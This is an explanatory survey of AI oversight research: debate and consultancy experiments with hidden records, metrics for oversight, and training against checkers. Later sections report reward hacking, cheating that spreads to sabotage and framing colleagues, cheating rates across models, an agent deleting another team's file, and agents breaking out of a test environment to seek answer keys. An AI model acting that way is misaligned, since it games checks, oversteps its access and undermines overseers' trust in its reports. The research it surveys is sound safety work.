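An experimenter can hide a record from the overseer during a test and use it afterward to score the overseer's answers. Suppose a chemical database lists how strongly two compounds block an enzyme, both measured in the same assay. The overseer must decide which compound is stronger without seeing the database. In a debate, two copies of a more capable AI model see the entries, and each argues for a different compound. In consultancy, only one copy argues. The overseer then picks a compound, often with a probability, and the experimenter scores the choice against the entries. Other overseers answer the same questions without help, and a third group answers them with the database open. After a few hundred questions, the experimenter can compare the groups to see whether the arguments helped and how much room for improvement remains.

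The flaw in this example is that a debater who may quote the two measurements can end the debate in one line. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where they hid science fiction stories from people who answered questions about them. They let each debater quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. They left out questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle. They also deducted points from the overseer for every extra round, since a long enough debate would reveal the whole text.

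Michael and colleagues chose fiction because nobody could know the answers beforehand. In 91% of their debates, the overseer initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A researcher who hides a public database from an AI overseer can't assume the overseer will start out this uncertain, because it may have been trained on the entries.

### Information gaps and skill gaps

Hiding a text or a database from the overseer creates an information gap, meaning that the overseer could answer the question if given the record. In a skill gap, the overseer has all the relevant material but can't work out the answer from it, like someone who reads every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is valid.

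Experimenters can create a skill gap by withholding a computed verdict instead of a document. For example, they can show the overseer a programming problem and a proposed program but withhold the test results. The overseer then has the information needed to judge the program but lacks the programming skill to be sure whether it is correct.

Debaters can close an information gap just by quoting a decisive passage, which spares the overseer from having to follow a difficult argument. Supervising a system that reasons better than its overseer will often require closing a skill gap, and success in experiments that hide a story from the overseer is only indirect evidence that debate can do that.

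### Measuring whether the help worked

The simplest measure is overseer accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the record. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows that an overseer can score well on this measure without providing any oversight. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so an overseer who believed whatever the model said would be more than 90% accurate.

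People may do something similar in real experiments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model is right on 75% of them, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score about 70% by guessing the rest, but 85% by copying the model's answers to them. That is better than either the person or the model would score alone, even though the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions where they needed help.

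In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that this strategy contributed to the encouraging results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants chatted with a model about exam questions. In the transcripts, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This doesn't prove that people deferred, because harder questions may have needed more discussion. The pattern was absent on QuALITY, where participants didn't have time to read the whole story, so they could seldom answer from their own knowledge.

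In an experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo alone got 75% of hard questions right, while people who consulted it got 69%. People who also read short AI-written arguments for both answers got 73%. In another experiment, 106 freelancers could check GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. An oversight method should therefore have to do better than simply accepting the model's answers, as well as better than an unaided overseer.

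Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that gives no credit for deference, the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the overseer gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the same probability for the false answer. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the overseer believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29 (with natural logarithms). The credulous overseer believes both with probability 1, so the ASD is 0. A positive ASD means that a model scores higher by arguing for the truth, which a training method needs. An experimenter can compute the ASD only for questions with known answers, because someone has to assign the model the true answer in one run and the false one in the other.

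In a demonstration on 100 school maths problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of the arguing models a calculator that the overseer, GPT-4o mini, did not have. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than letting the overseer answer alone, apparently because questioning a single adviser made GPT-4o mini easier to mislead. The demonstration is small, and the "lying" models were ordinary models told to defend a wrong answer, so a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently.

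ASD shows which way a method pushes the model, but not how close the overseer comes to someone who has the record. The share of the gap recovered measures that:

share recovered = (assisted − unassisted) ÷ (ceiling − unassisted)

All three terms are overseer accuracies, and the ceiling is the accuracy of an overseer with the record. If overseers score 60% alone, 75% with help and 95% with the record, the share is 15 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.43. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced a measure of the same form, the performance gap recovered, but the experiments here involve no training and score the overseer.

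### The first debates with hidden texts

Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Overseers who read the debates were right 84% of the time. Those who instead questioned a single consultant, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time, were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

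A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each debate ran for three rounds, and a program checked every quote against the hidden story and marked it as verified or unverified.

| Accuracy | AI overseers | Human overseers |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
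| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| With the story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

Debate recovered about 0.62 of the gap for the AI overseers. For human overseers, the share depends heavily on how accurate people with the story are assumed to be. It is 0.97 if they are right 89% of the time, a figure Khan and colleagues took from an earlier study and regard as a lower bound, and 0.70 if they are always right. More persuasive debaters made overseers more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

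Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then ran debates on nine tasks, three with an article hidden from the overseer and six without. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the three tasks with a hidden article, it also beat the overseer's unaided answers, but it did not beat an overseer who had the article. On the other six tasks, which included maths, logic and science, its advantage over unaided answers was small or absent. Much of debate's success in earlier experiments had evidently come from giving the overseer information it lacked.

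Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Overseers believed the consultant about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. They were much better at rejecting wrong choices in a debate.

### When the overseer can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied the skill gap again in May 2026 with more capable models. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and drawing the correct grid. The stronger model in each pair solved 60% to 74% of its problems unaided, and the overseer solved 12% to 65%.

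A proposer writes an answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model, acting as overseer, marks the answer as correct or incorrect. The overseer sees the problem, the answer and the speeches, but not the test results or the correct grid. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same answer and there is no critic.

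Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". An overseer who always says "correct" does badly on this measure, no matter how many answers are right. The researchers also reviewed transcripts where the verdict was right to see whether the overseer had checked the answer itself, for example by working through a test case.

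| Stronger model and overseer | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points (95% interval) | Overseer did its own check: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
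| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the overseer treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the overseer, and the overseer did less checking itself once it had a critic to summarise. Because no pair met only one of these conditions, the five pairs can't show whether either would be enough alone.

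Where debate helped, overseers accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, this is the right error to reduce, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for it. A single opening critique worked as well as the full debate. Giving the overseer a second consultant instead of a critic did not help.

Debate's 14-point gain in the first pair shrank in two further tests. The original prompt had told the overseer to be suspicious of the proposer's defence; a simpler prompt made consultancy work better and cut the gain to 7.3 points. Replacing the overseer with a copy of the stronger model cut it to 3.3 points. Debate's score hardly moved (83.3 to 83.7), but consultancy's rose from 69.2 to 80.5 because the stronger overseer could find on its own most of what the critic would have pointed out.

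On a different programming benchmark, the debate transcripts also exposed mismatches between problem statements and the tests meant to check solutions, and Elasky and colleagues built a corrected version of the benchmark. The arguments in an oversight experiment can therefore help researchers find errors in its answer key.

### What overseers believe beforehand

The overseers in the hidden-story experiments started with no opinion, which is unusual. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) studied overseers who started with a belief that may be false.

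Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also think US policy in the 1970s promoted exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. They arranged for about half of the overseers to start with the true general belief and half with the false one. Each overseer chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither debater had a text hidden from the overseer, so any advantage came from what the model knew and how well it argued.

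The human experiments produced 507 decisions. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Other participants read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was too close to chance to establish that the benefit carried over.

The main result is only weak evidence that debate improves accuracy. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so 57.6% has a sampling error of roughly 10 points either way and is compatible with guessing. The group also started below 50%, so part of the rise could be recovery from an unlucky start. Other evidence also suggests that debate helps. Among people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, though this rise was not significant after correction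 for multiple comparisons. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Combining individual verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

Without any induced belief, most of the commercial AI overseers already chose the true statement about 85% of the time or more before the debate, presumably because they had seen the facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

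Carro and colleagues then used prompts to give the models true or false beliefs about each topic. Among models given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompts told each model to answer from an assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so the result is poor evidence about beliefs that a model really has.

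Carro and colleagues also wrote the ground-truth statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. The same design would work just as well with statements taken from a record, which would remove this doubt about the ground truth.

### How the results fit together

The title of Carro's paper overstates its results, since GPT-5.2 and some of the models with induced beliefs did improve. Three of Elasky's five AI overseers also improved. The experiments suggest that debate helps when it gives overseers something they lack and can use. The clearest example is a quote from a hidden story. People who knew little about supersonic airliners could use the facts the debaters supplied, while most of the commercial models already had them. In programming and puzzles, overseers needed a critic that could spot errors they would miss, and they had to check its claims.

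This would also explain why Elasky's stronger overseer gained so little. At the other extreme, an overseer can be too weak to assess the arguments, as Gemma-3-4B may have been. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is intermediate. This fits the results, but they didn't test it by varying the gap alone, and the two experiments also differed in their tasks and in whether debaters could choose their side.

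Overseers' confidence seems to matter too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own view. False claims did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth. Hiding a record puts every overseer in the unconfident group, where a lone adviser can apparently persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones. Carro's less confident participants gained slightly more from debate than the confident ones, as one would hope when an opponent can reply, but the difference was within sampling error.

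### Right verdict, wrong reason

Under all of these scores, an overseer succeeds if the verdict matches the record, whatever the reason for the verdict. Suppose a program skips the last item in a list, and the overseer rejects it in the mistaken belief that it crashes on negative numbers. The verdict is right, but the overseer missed the actual bug and could have rejected a correct program for the same reason. If a debater invented the crash, debate also gets credit for a success that came from misleading the overseer.

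*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of worked solutions, some correct and some flawed. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the errors, recorded the location or what was wrong. For a set of hard science questions, specialists wrote or revised flawed solutions meant to fool a non-expert with internet access, and marked the first wrong step. An experimenter can then score an overseer separately on noticing that a solution is flawed and on naming the actual flaw.

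The two scores differ widely in the programming collection. It has 648 problems, each with a proposed program, and about half of the programs contain a planted bug. GPT-4 wrote one argument that each program works and one that it doesn't, and programmers looked for faults in the arguments. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues deliberately picked buggy programs that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as buggy, so this isn't a normal error rate. It does show that a correct conclusion is poor evidence of sound reasoning when the model was told which conclusion to reach.

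In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues tested newer models on these arguments. The best model scored an F1 of 0.970 at judging whether an argument reached the right verdict about a program. When the argument was wrong, the best model named the same problem as the human expert 76.8% of the time. In the hardest set, where arguments reached the right verdict for faulty reasons, the best model identified the fault in only 40.1% of cases.

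Experts compared with one another scored even lower, at 59.6% and 26.4%. Two careful programmers can describe the same bug differently or notice different faults in a bad argument. Another AI model decided whether the descriptions matched, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to grade reasons. Marking the location of the first error, as in the science collection, makes grading easier but leaves some room for disagreement.

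### An illustration with a citator

A legal record could supply both the verdict and much of the reason for it. For example, an experimenter could ask people without legal training whether a Supreme Court case is still good law on a particular point, for a given court on a given date. These overseers would read the original opinion, but only the debaters would have a citator and the later opinions. One debater would argue that the case is still good law and the other that it isn't, and a program would check their quotes.

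*Booth v. Maryland* would provide two questions, one about the part that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled and one about the surviving ban on a victim's relatives saying what sentence they want. A debater who falsely argues that this ban is gone can accurately quote *Payne* on overruling *Booth*. Verifying the quote doesn't settle the debate, because the opponent still has to explain how much of *Booth* was overruled.

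Of 400 questions, half could concern points that the Court has overruled and half points that later courts criticised but left standing. Separate groups of overseers would answer them with no help, with one adviser, with a debate, and with the citator and opinions in front of them. If accuracy were 60% without help and 75% with debate, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.033

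The 15-point difference would then have a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. With 100 questions in each group, the margin would be about 13 points, nearly as large as the effect. The share of the gap recovered is less precise. It would be 0.43 with a measured ceiling of 95%, with a range of roughly 0.28 to 0.58. These margins assume independent verdicts and would be wider if a few people supplied most of the answers.

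A fifth group could receive the relevant later opinions but not the citator. These overseers would have the information and lack only the skill to interpret it, so their results would show how much of the benefit came from each kind of help. To catch right verdicts with wrong reasons, the experimenter could also ask overseers who answer "no longer good law" to name the decision responsible and the passage that matters. The decision could be checked against the citator, but a lawyer would probably have to grade the choice of passage. Lawyers should also check the questions beforehand, since a citator's codes may not show which point a court overruled.

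### Which records researchers have used

These experiments mostly use answer keys and program tests, and none hides an institutional record of the kind in this example. Mathematics has had the most attention. Kenton et al. and Pallavi Sudhir et al. both used school maths problems, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) extends debate to training on mathematics with checkable final answers. None of the studies had overseers assess a proof while hiding a proof checker's verdict from them.

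Chemistry appears only among graduate-level science questions whose writers supplied the answers, rather than taking them from a compound database. Law appears in *FindTheFlaws* and in the experiments on confirmation bias. *FindTheFlaws* has ten legal questions on contracts and evidence, adapted from a bar exam guide. Practising attorneys checked 522 sentences of AI-written argument about these questions and disagreed on whether 103 of the sentences had a problem. Neither study used a citator or the outcome of an appeal.

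None of the experiments used a bibliographic or retraction database. Such databases make it easy to score a verdict, but a single quoted entry would settle most of the questions they can answer. A better subject for debate would be whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, but the experimenter would again have to pay someone to read the paper.

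## What happens when models are trained against a checker

The experiments in the previous section use the answer key only to score an overseer's verdicts. Training uses a checker many thousands of times and updates the model after each batch of verdicts, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw that would only slightly distort a test score.

### The training loop

In training with a verifiable reward, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model to make the answers that passed more likely and the others less likely. If three of eight answers pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.375, so each passing answer gets a push of +0.625 and each failing answer a push of −0.375. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the scores. If all eight answers pass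 or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Training reinforces an answer that passes the checker equally strongly whatever the reason it passed, so a wrong answer that gets through counts as much as a right one. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The classifier looks accurate as long as the hospital predicts the diagnosis.

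Because the model tries many answers to each question, it will sometimes find a wrong one that passes the checker. If the method that produced it passes more reliably than trying to solve the problem, training reinforces that method more often, and the model uses it increasingly often. This is how the chemistry model ether0 came to add nitrogen gas to its syntheses.

### Training on one checker and measuring with another

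A rich record lets researchers measure this problem because it can support checks of different strictness. For example, they could train a model to answer research questions with citations, and reward it whenever a bibliographic database contains the cited paper. They could keep a stricter checker out of training and use it only for measurement. This held-out checker would read each cited paper and decide whether it supports the model's claim.

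Every so often, the researchers would run both checkers on fresh answers and plot the weak checker's score on the horizontal axis and the other checker's score on the vertical axis. If the model is learning to cite well, the points move up and to the right. If it is only learning to pass the database check, they move to the right but stay level or fall.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has two habits when citing papers. In 19 answers out of 20, it tries to recall a paper on the exact point. The paper it cites exists 60% of the time and supports the claim 45% of the time. In the remaining answers, it cites a famous paper in the field, which always exists but supports the claim only 10% of the time. In each round, the trainer keeps the answers that pass the existence check and retrains the model to produce more like them, so each habit spreads in proportion to how often it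 passes.

| Round | Answers citing a famous paper | Citation exists (weak checker) | Source supports the claim (held-out checker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 62% | 43% |
| 4 | 29% | 72% | 35% |
| 8 | 76% | 90% | 18% |
| 12 | 96% | 98% | 11% |

The third column correctly shows that training nearly eliminates fabricated citations, but it doesn't show that the share of passing citations that support the claim falls from 70% to 12%. A real model would probably also get better at recalling the right papers, so both scores might rise for a while before diverging.

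The researchers can't use the held-out checker to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep, because they would be selecting models that pass it. The held-out checker will also make mistakes, as HalluHard's automated pipeline did. A model could drift towards answers that the checker misjudges, so people should check a sample of its verdicts at the end of training as well as at the start.

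Gaps in the record would also affect what a model learns. Ovcharov's sparse record was most likely to omit rarely cited articles of law, so a model trained against it would lose reward for citing them even when they were correct, and would learn to cite popular articles instead.

Ovcharov also defines two stricter checks that could be held out. A citation is relevant if at least one court decision on a similar question cites the same article, and it is timely if the article was in force on the date in question. He combines them with the existence check as

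quality = exists × ½ (relevant + timely)

where each term is 1 or 0, so an invented article always scores 0. He has not computed either of the new terms, and considers this the main open problem. The relevance check would have a loophole as well. Decisions of every kind cite certain procedural articles, such as those on court costs, so a model could often pass by citing one of them.

### Measured gaps

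A small open experiment shows how quickly a reward can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 100 school maths problems, with a prompt asking for the final answer between two tags. One run rewarded the tags and ignored the number inside them. Another rewarded the right number anywhere in the answer, including the working. A third combined the two rewards. In the table, an answer counts as accurate if its last number is correct.

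| What the reward measured | Correct format, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both (30% format, 70% number) | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

In the format-only run, most of the fall in accuracy came in the first 20 of 100 training steps, when accuracy dropped to 6.0% and the format score reached 0.968. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was nearly perfect. In the second run, the format score collapsed because nothing rewarded format. Each run was done only once, so the small differences in the table mean little, but a fall in accuracy from 23% to under 3% is unlikely to be chance.

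In the same experiment, the most accurate checker was not obviously the best one to train on. About 30% of the answers accepted by the "right number anywhere" rule were wrong, compared with 4% for the rule that checks only the last number. Yet the model trained on the last-number rule got 32% of test problems right, while the untrained model got 46%. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 50 problems and the trained model did better than the untrained one when answers were sampled with some randomness. Whether training appears to have helped can therefore depend on how the models are tested.

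*Investigating reward hacking* describes a larger testbed built by the open research group EleutherAI. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploitable checker, each with a different weakness. Some weaknesses are trivial to exploit, while others are hard for the best open coding models. A secure checker scores the same programs. If a program passes the exploitable checker but fails the secure one, the model may have cheated, so the difference between the two rewards indicates how much the model is cheating.

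That difference can also arise from honest mistakes. Some of the exploitable checkers run too few tests, so a genuine attempt with a bug can pass them. EleutherAI found that many of the apparent hacks in an early training run were of this kind. A researcher using citations would have the same difficulty, because a model that cites a real paper that doesn't support its claim may have misread the paper.

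EleutherAI had trouble getting models to exploit the checkers. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it, so the harm a flawed checker does may vary greatly between models.

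The group then trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were about equally capable, each succeeding about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

### Teaching a model to prefer real citations

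A record can also supply training examples without checking the model's answers. Ovcharov took 2,244 Ukrainian court decisions from 2024 and wrote two short texts for each, one with the decision's real citations and one in which a program had corrupted a citation. He then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to prefer the first. The method, direct preference optimisation, compares the probabilities p that the model now gives the two texts with the probabilities p₀ it gave them before training:

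margin = log [p(real) ÷ p₀(real)] − log [p(corrupted) ÷ p₀(corrupted)]

Training increases this margin. On 224 pairs kept out of training, the model preferred the real citation 99.7% of the time, averaged over three runs. Lawyers had not labelled any of the data. The first version of Ovcharov's paper called the citation graph "an effective algorithmic substitute for human oversight", a claim he has since withdrawn.

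The two texts in a pair come from the same template and differ only in the corrupted citation, which is usually easy to spot. In about a quarter of the pairs, the program replaced the article number with one between 9000 and 9999. No Ukrainian code has articles in that range, so a model can reject these citations just because the number is too long. In about half, the program replaced the code with an unrelated one, for instance by changing Article 625 of the Civil Code to Article 625 of the Criminal Code. A model can detect these because the code doesn't fit the surrounding text. The model passed 95% accuracy within 30 of 339 training steps, as one would expect if it had found such shortcuts.

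In the remaining quarter of pairs, the program substituted another real article from the same code. The model must have got nearly all of these right too, since it made at most one mistake in 224 pairs. It could probably have done so just by preferring familiar numbers, because courts cite some articles far more often than others, and an article picked at random is usually an obscure one.

Ovcharov suggests making the corruptions harder by choosing neighbouring articles from the same chapter, or articles that Parliament had repealed before the decision. The first version of the paper said one type of corruption used laws passed after the decision, but the code never checked dates. Even with better pairs, researchers would have to test the model on its own answers, because recognising the better of two citations is easier than producing a good one.

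### Do the reported gains hold up?

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that this kind of training works in fields with reliable checkers, but they argue that researchers often overstate the gains, for three reasons.

Some comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If a comparison counts any success in eight attempts for the trained model but gives the original only one attempt, much of the apparent improvement comes from the extra attempts.

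Tu and colleagues retested several trained models under the same conditions to find out how much such choices matter. One model's reported 46.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition fell to 30.9%, and another's 39.3% fell to 31.5%. But only eight of the 14 published scores in their main comparison were higher than the retest, and the other six were lower. These results are good evidence that the scores are unstable, but weaker evidence that they are systematically inflated. Random variation alone can move a score on that competition by three to five points.

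The second criticism is that models stop admitting ignorance. A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's V3 model left 480 unanswered, while R1, the version trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its stated confidence was better justified. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the number of unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63 with no gain in accuracy.

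Verifiable rewards may not have caused that drop. A version of the same Qwen model trained only to imitate written reasoning, without reinforcement learning, left just 76 questions unanswered. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not unique to verifiable rewards. A designer can also change the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

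The third problem is that the test problems may have been in the models' training data. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem in an older collection, it produced the correct final answer 58% of the time. On problems from a 2025 competition, it scored 0%. The competition problems are harder, which may explain part of the difference, but a small Llama model scored under 3% on both sets.

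Researchers disagree about whether training against a checker teaches models anything new. Sceptics observe that the original model often catches up when given as many attempts as the trained one, which suggests that training mainly makes the model choose answers it could already produce. Tu and colleagues also set out three replies. Longer training, with controls on how far the model drifts, has produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original did not find, especially on problems where the original was weak. Rewarding correct but unlikely answers improved theorem proving. The gains from training also often look larger when a test requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

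As a remedy, they propose a reporting standard. Researchers should give both models the same number of attempts, plot accuracy as that number rises, and repeat each run at least three times. They should also test for memorisation and report how often the model abstains and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A held-out checker would still be necessary, because a model could exploit the checker that scores it even if the study met all these conditions.

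### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that when models learned to cheat in its coding environments, they also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Preventing the cheating reduced this effect, as did making safety training more varied and telling the model during training that exploiting the checker is acceptable, which is called "inoculation prompting". The idea is that a model with permission to cheat can learn to cheat without also learning the role of a rule-breaker.

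Because outsiders could not examine Anthropic's models or training environments, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce the result with public models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). In some runs, they explained three ways to cheat in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents about the same cheats.

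Most models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst model trained on documents alone misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. A second run with the same settings gave 39%. In two of the four models, misconduct rose after they read the documents but before any reinforcement learning, so part of the effect may come from reading about cheating rather than learning to do it. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly confirm the benefit of inoculation prompting. Models that had received such prompts had the highest misconduct rates on two of the tests.

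In a further experiment, GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 trained on a wider range of coding tasks, without any documents about cheating. Both came to cheat often, and also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no other misconduct. Anthropic again found a link between cheating and other misconduct in August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating can evidently spread to other misconduct, but whether it does seems to depend on the model and on how it learned to cheat.

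A related worry is that a model might come to care about its grader's approval for its own sake. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI use invented documents to teach a model what its grader favors and what another authority, such as users or the law, favors. They then track whose preferences the model follows during training with verifiable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

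### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan began publishing independent measurements in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the results, including three that InternetUA reports:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
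| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Low cheating rates are therefore achievable, although three models from one company range from 8% to 63%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers not only fooling a checker but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

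Rates also vary with the task and the definition. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI used an automated monitor to find the attempts. The monitor may miss some, so AISI regards its figures as lower bounds.

Agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

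Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misconduct. Capable agents may also try to get the answer key. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Court reports and bibliographic databases are mostly public, so an experimenter who trains a model against one has to either block the model's access to it or reward only claims that the model couldn't settle by copying an entry.

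## Judging claims that no record settles

For many claims, no record contains an answer that a model could copy. No database shows whether a company with several hundred pages of files has broken a law, and few records state plainly what legal principle a court decision establishes. An overseer can still look for contradictions, check the parts of an answer that a record does cover, ask experts, or wait for events to show who was right. Each of these methods catches only some errors.

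### Asking the same question twice

Dahl and colleagues wrote fourteen legal questions, five of which had no recorded answer, including the one about a case's central holding. They asked the models each of these five questions twice, with settings that let the answers vary, and used GPT-4 to decide whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so a contradiction proves an error even if nobody looks up the case. On central holdings, the models contradicted themselves at least 63% of the time.

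Dahl and colleagues treat such figures as a lower bound on the error rate, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice without contradicting itself. GPT-4, for instance, tended to say that a case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

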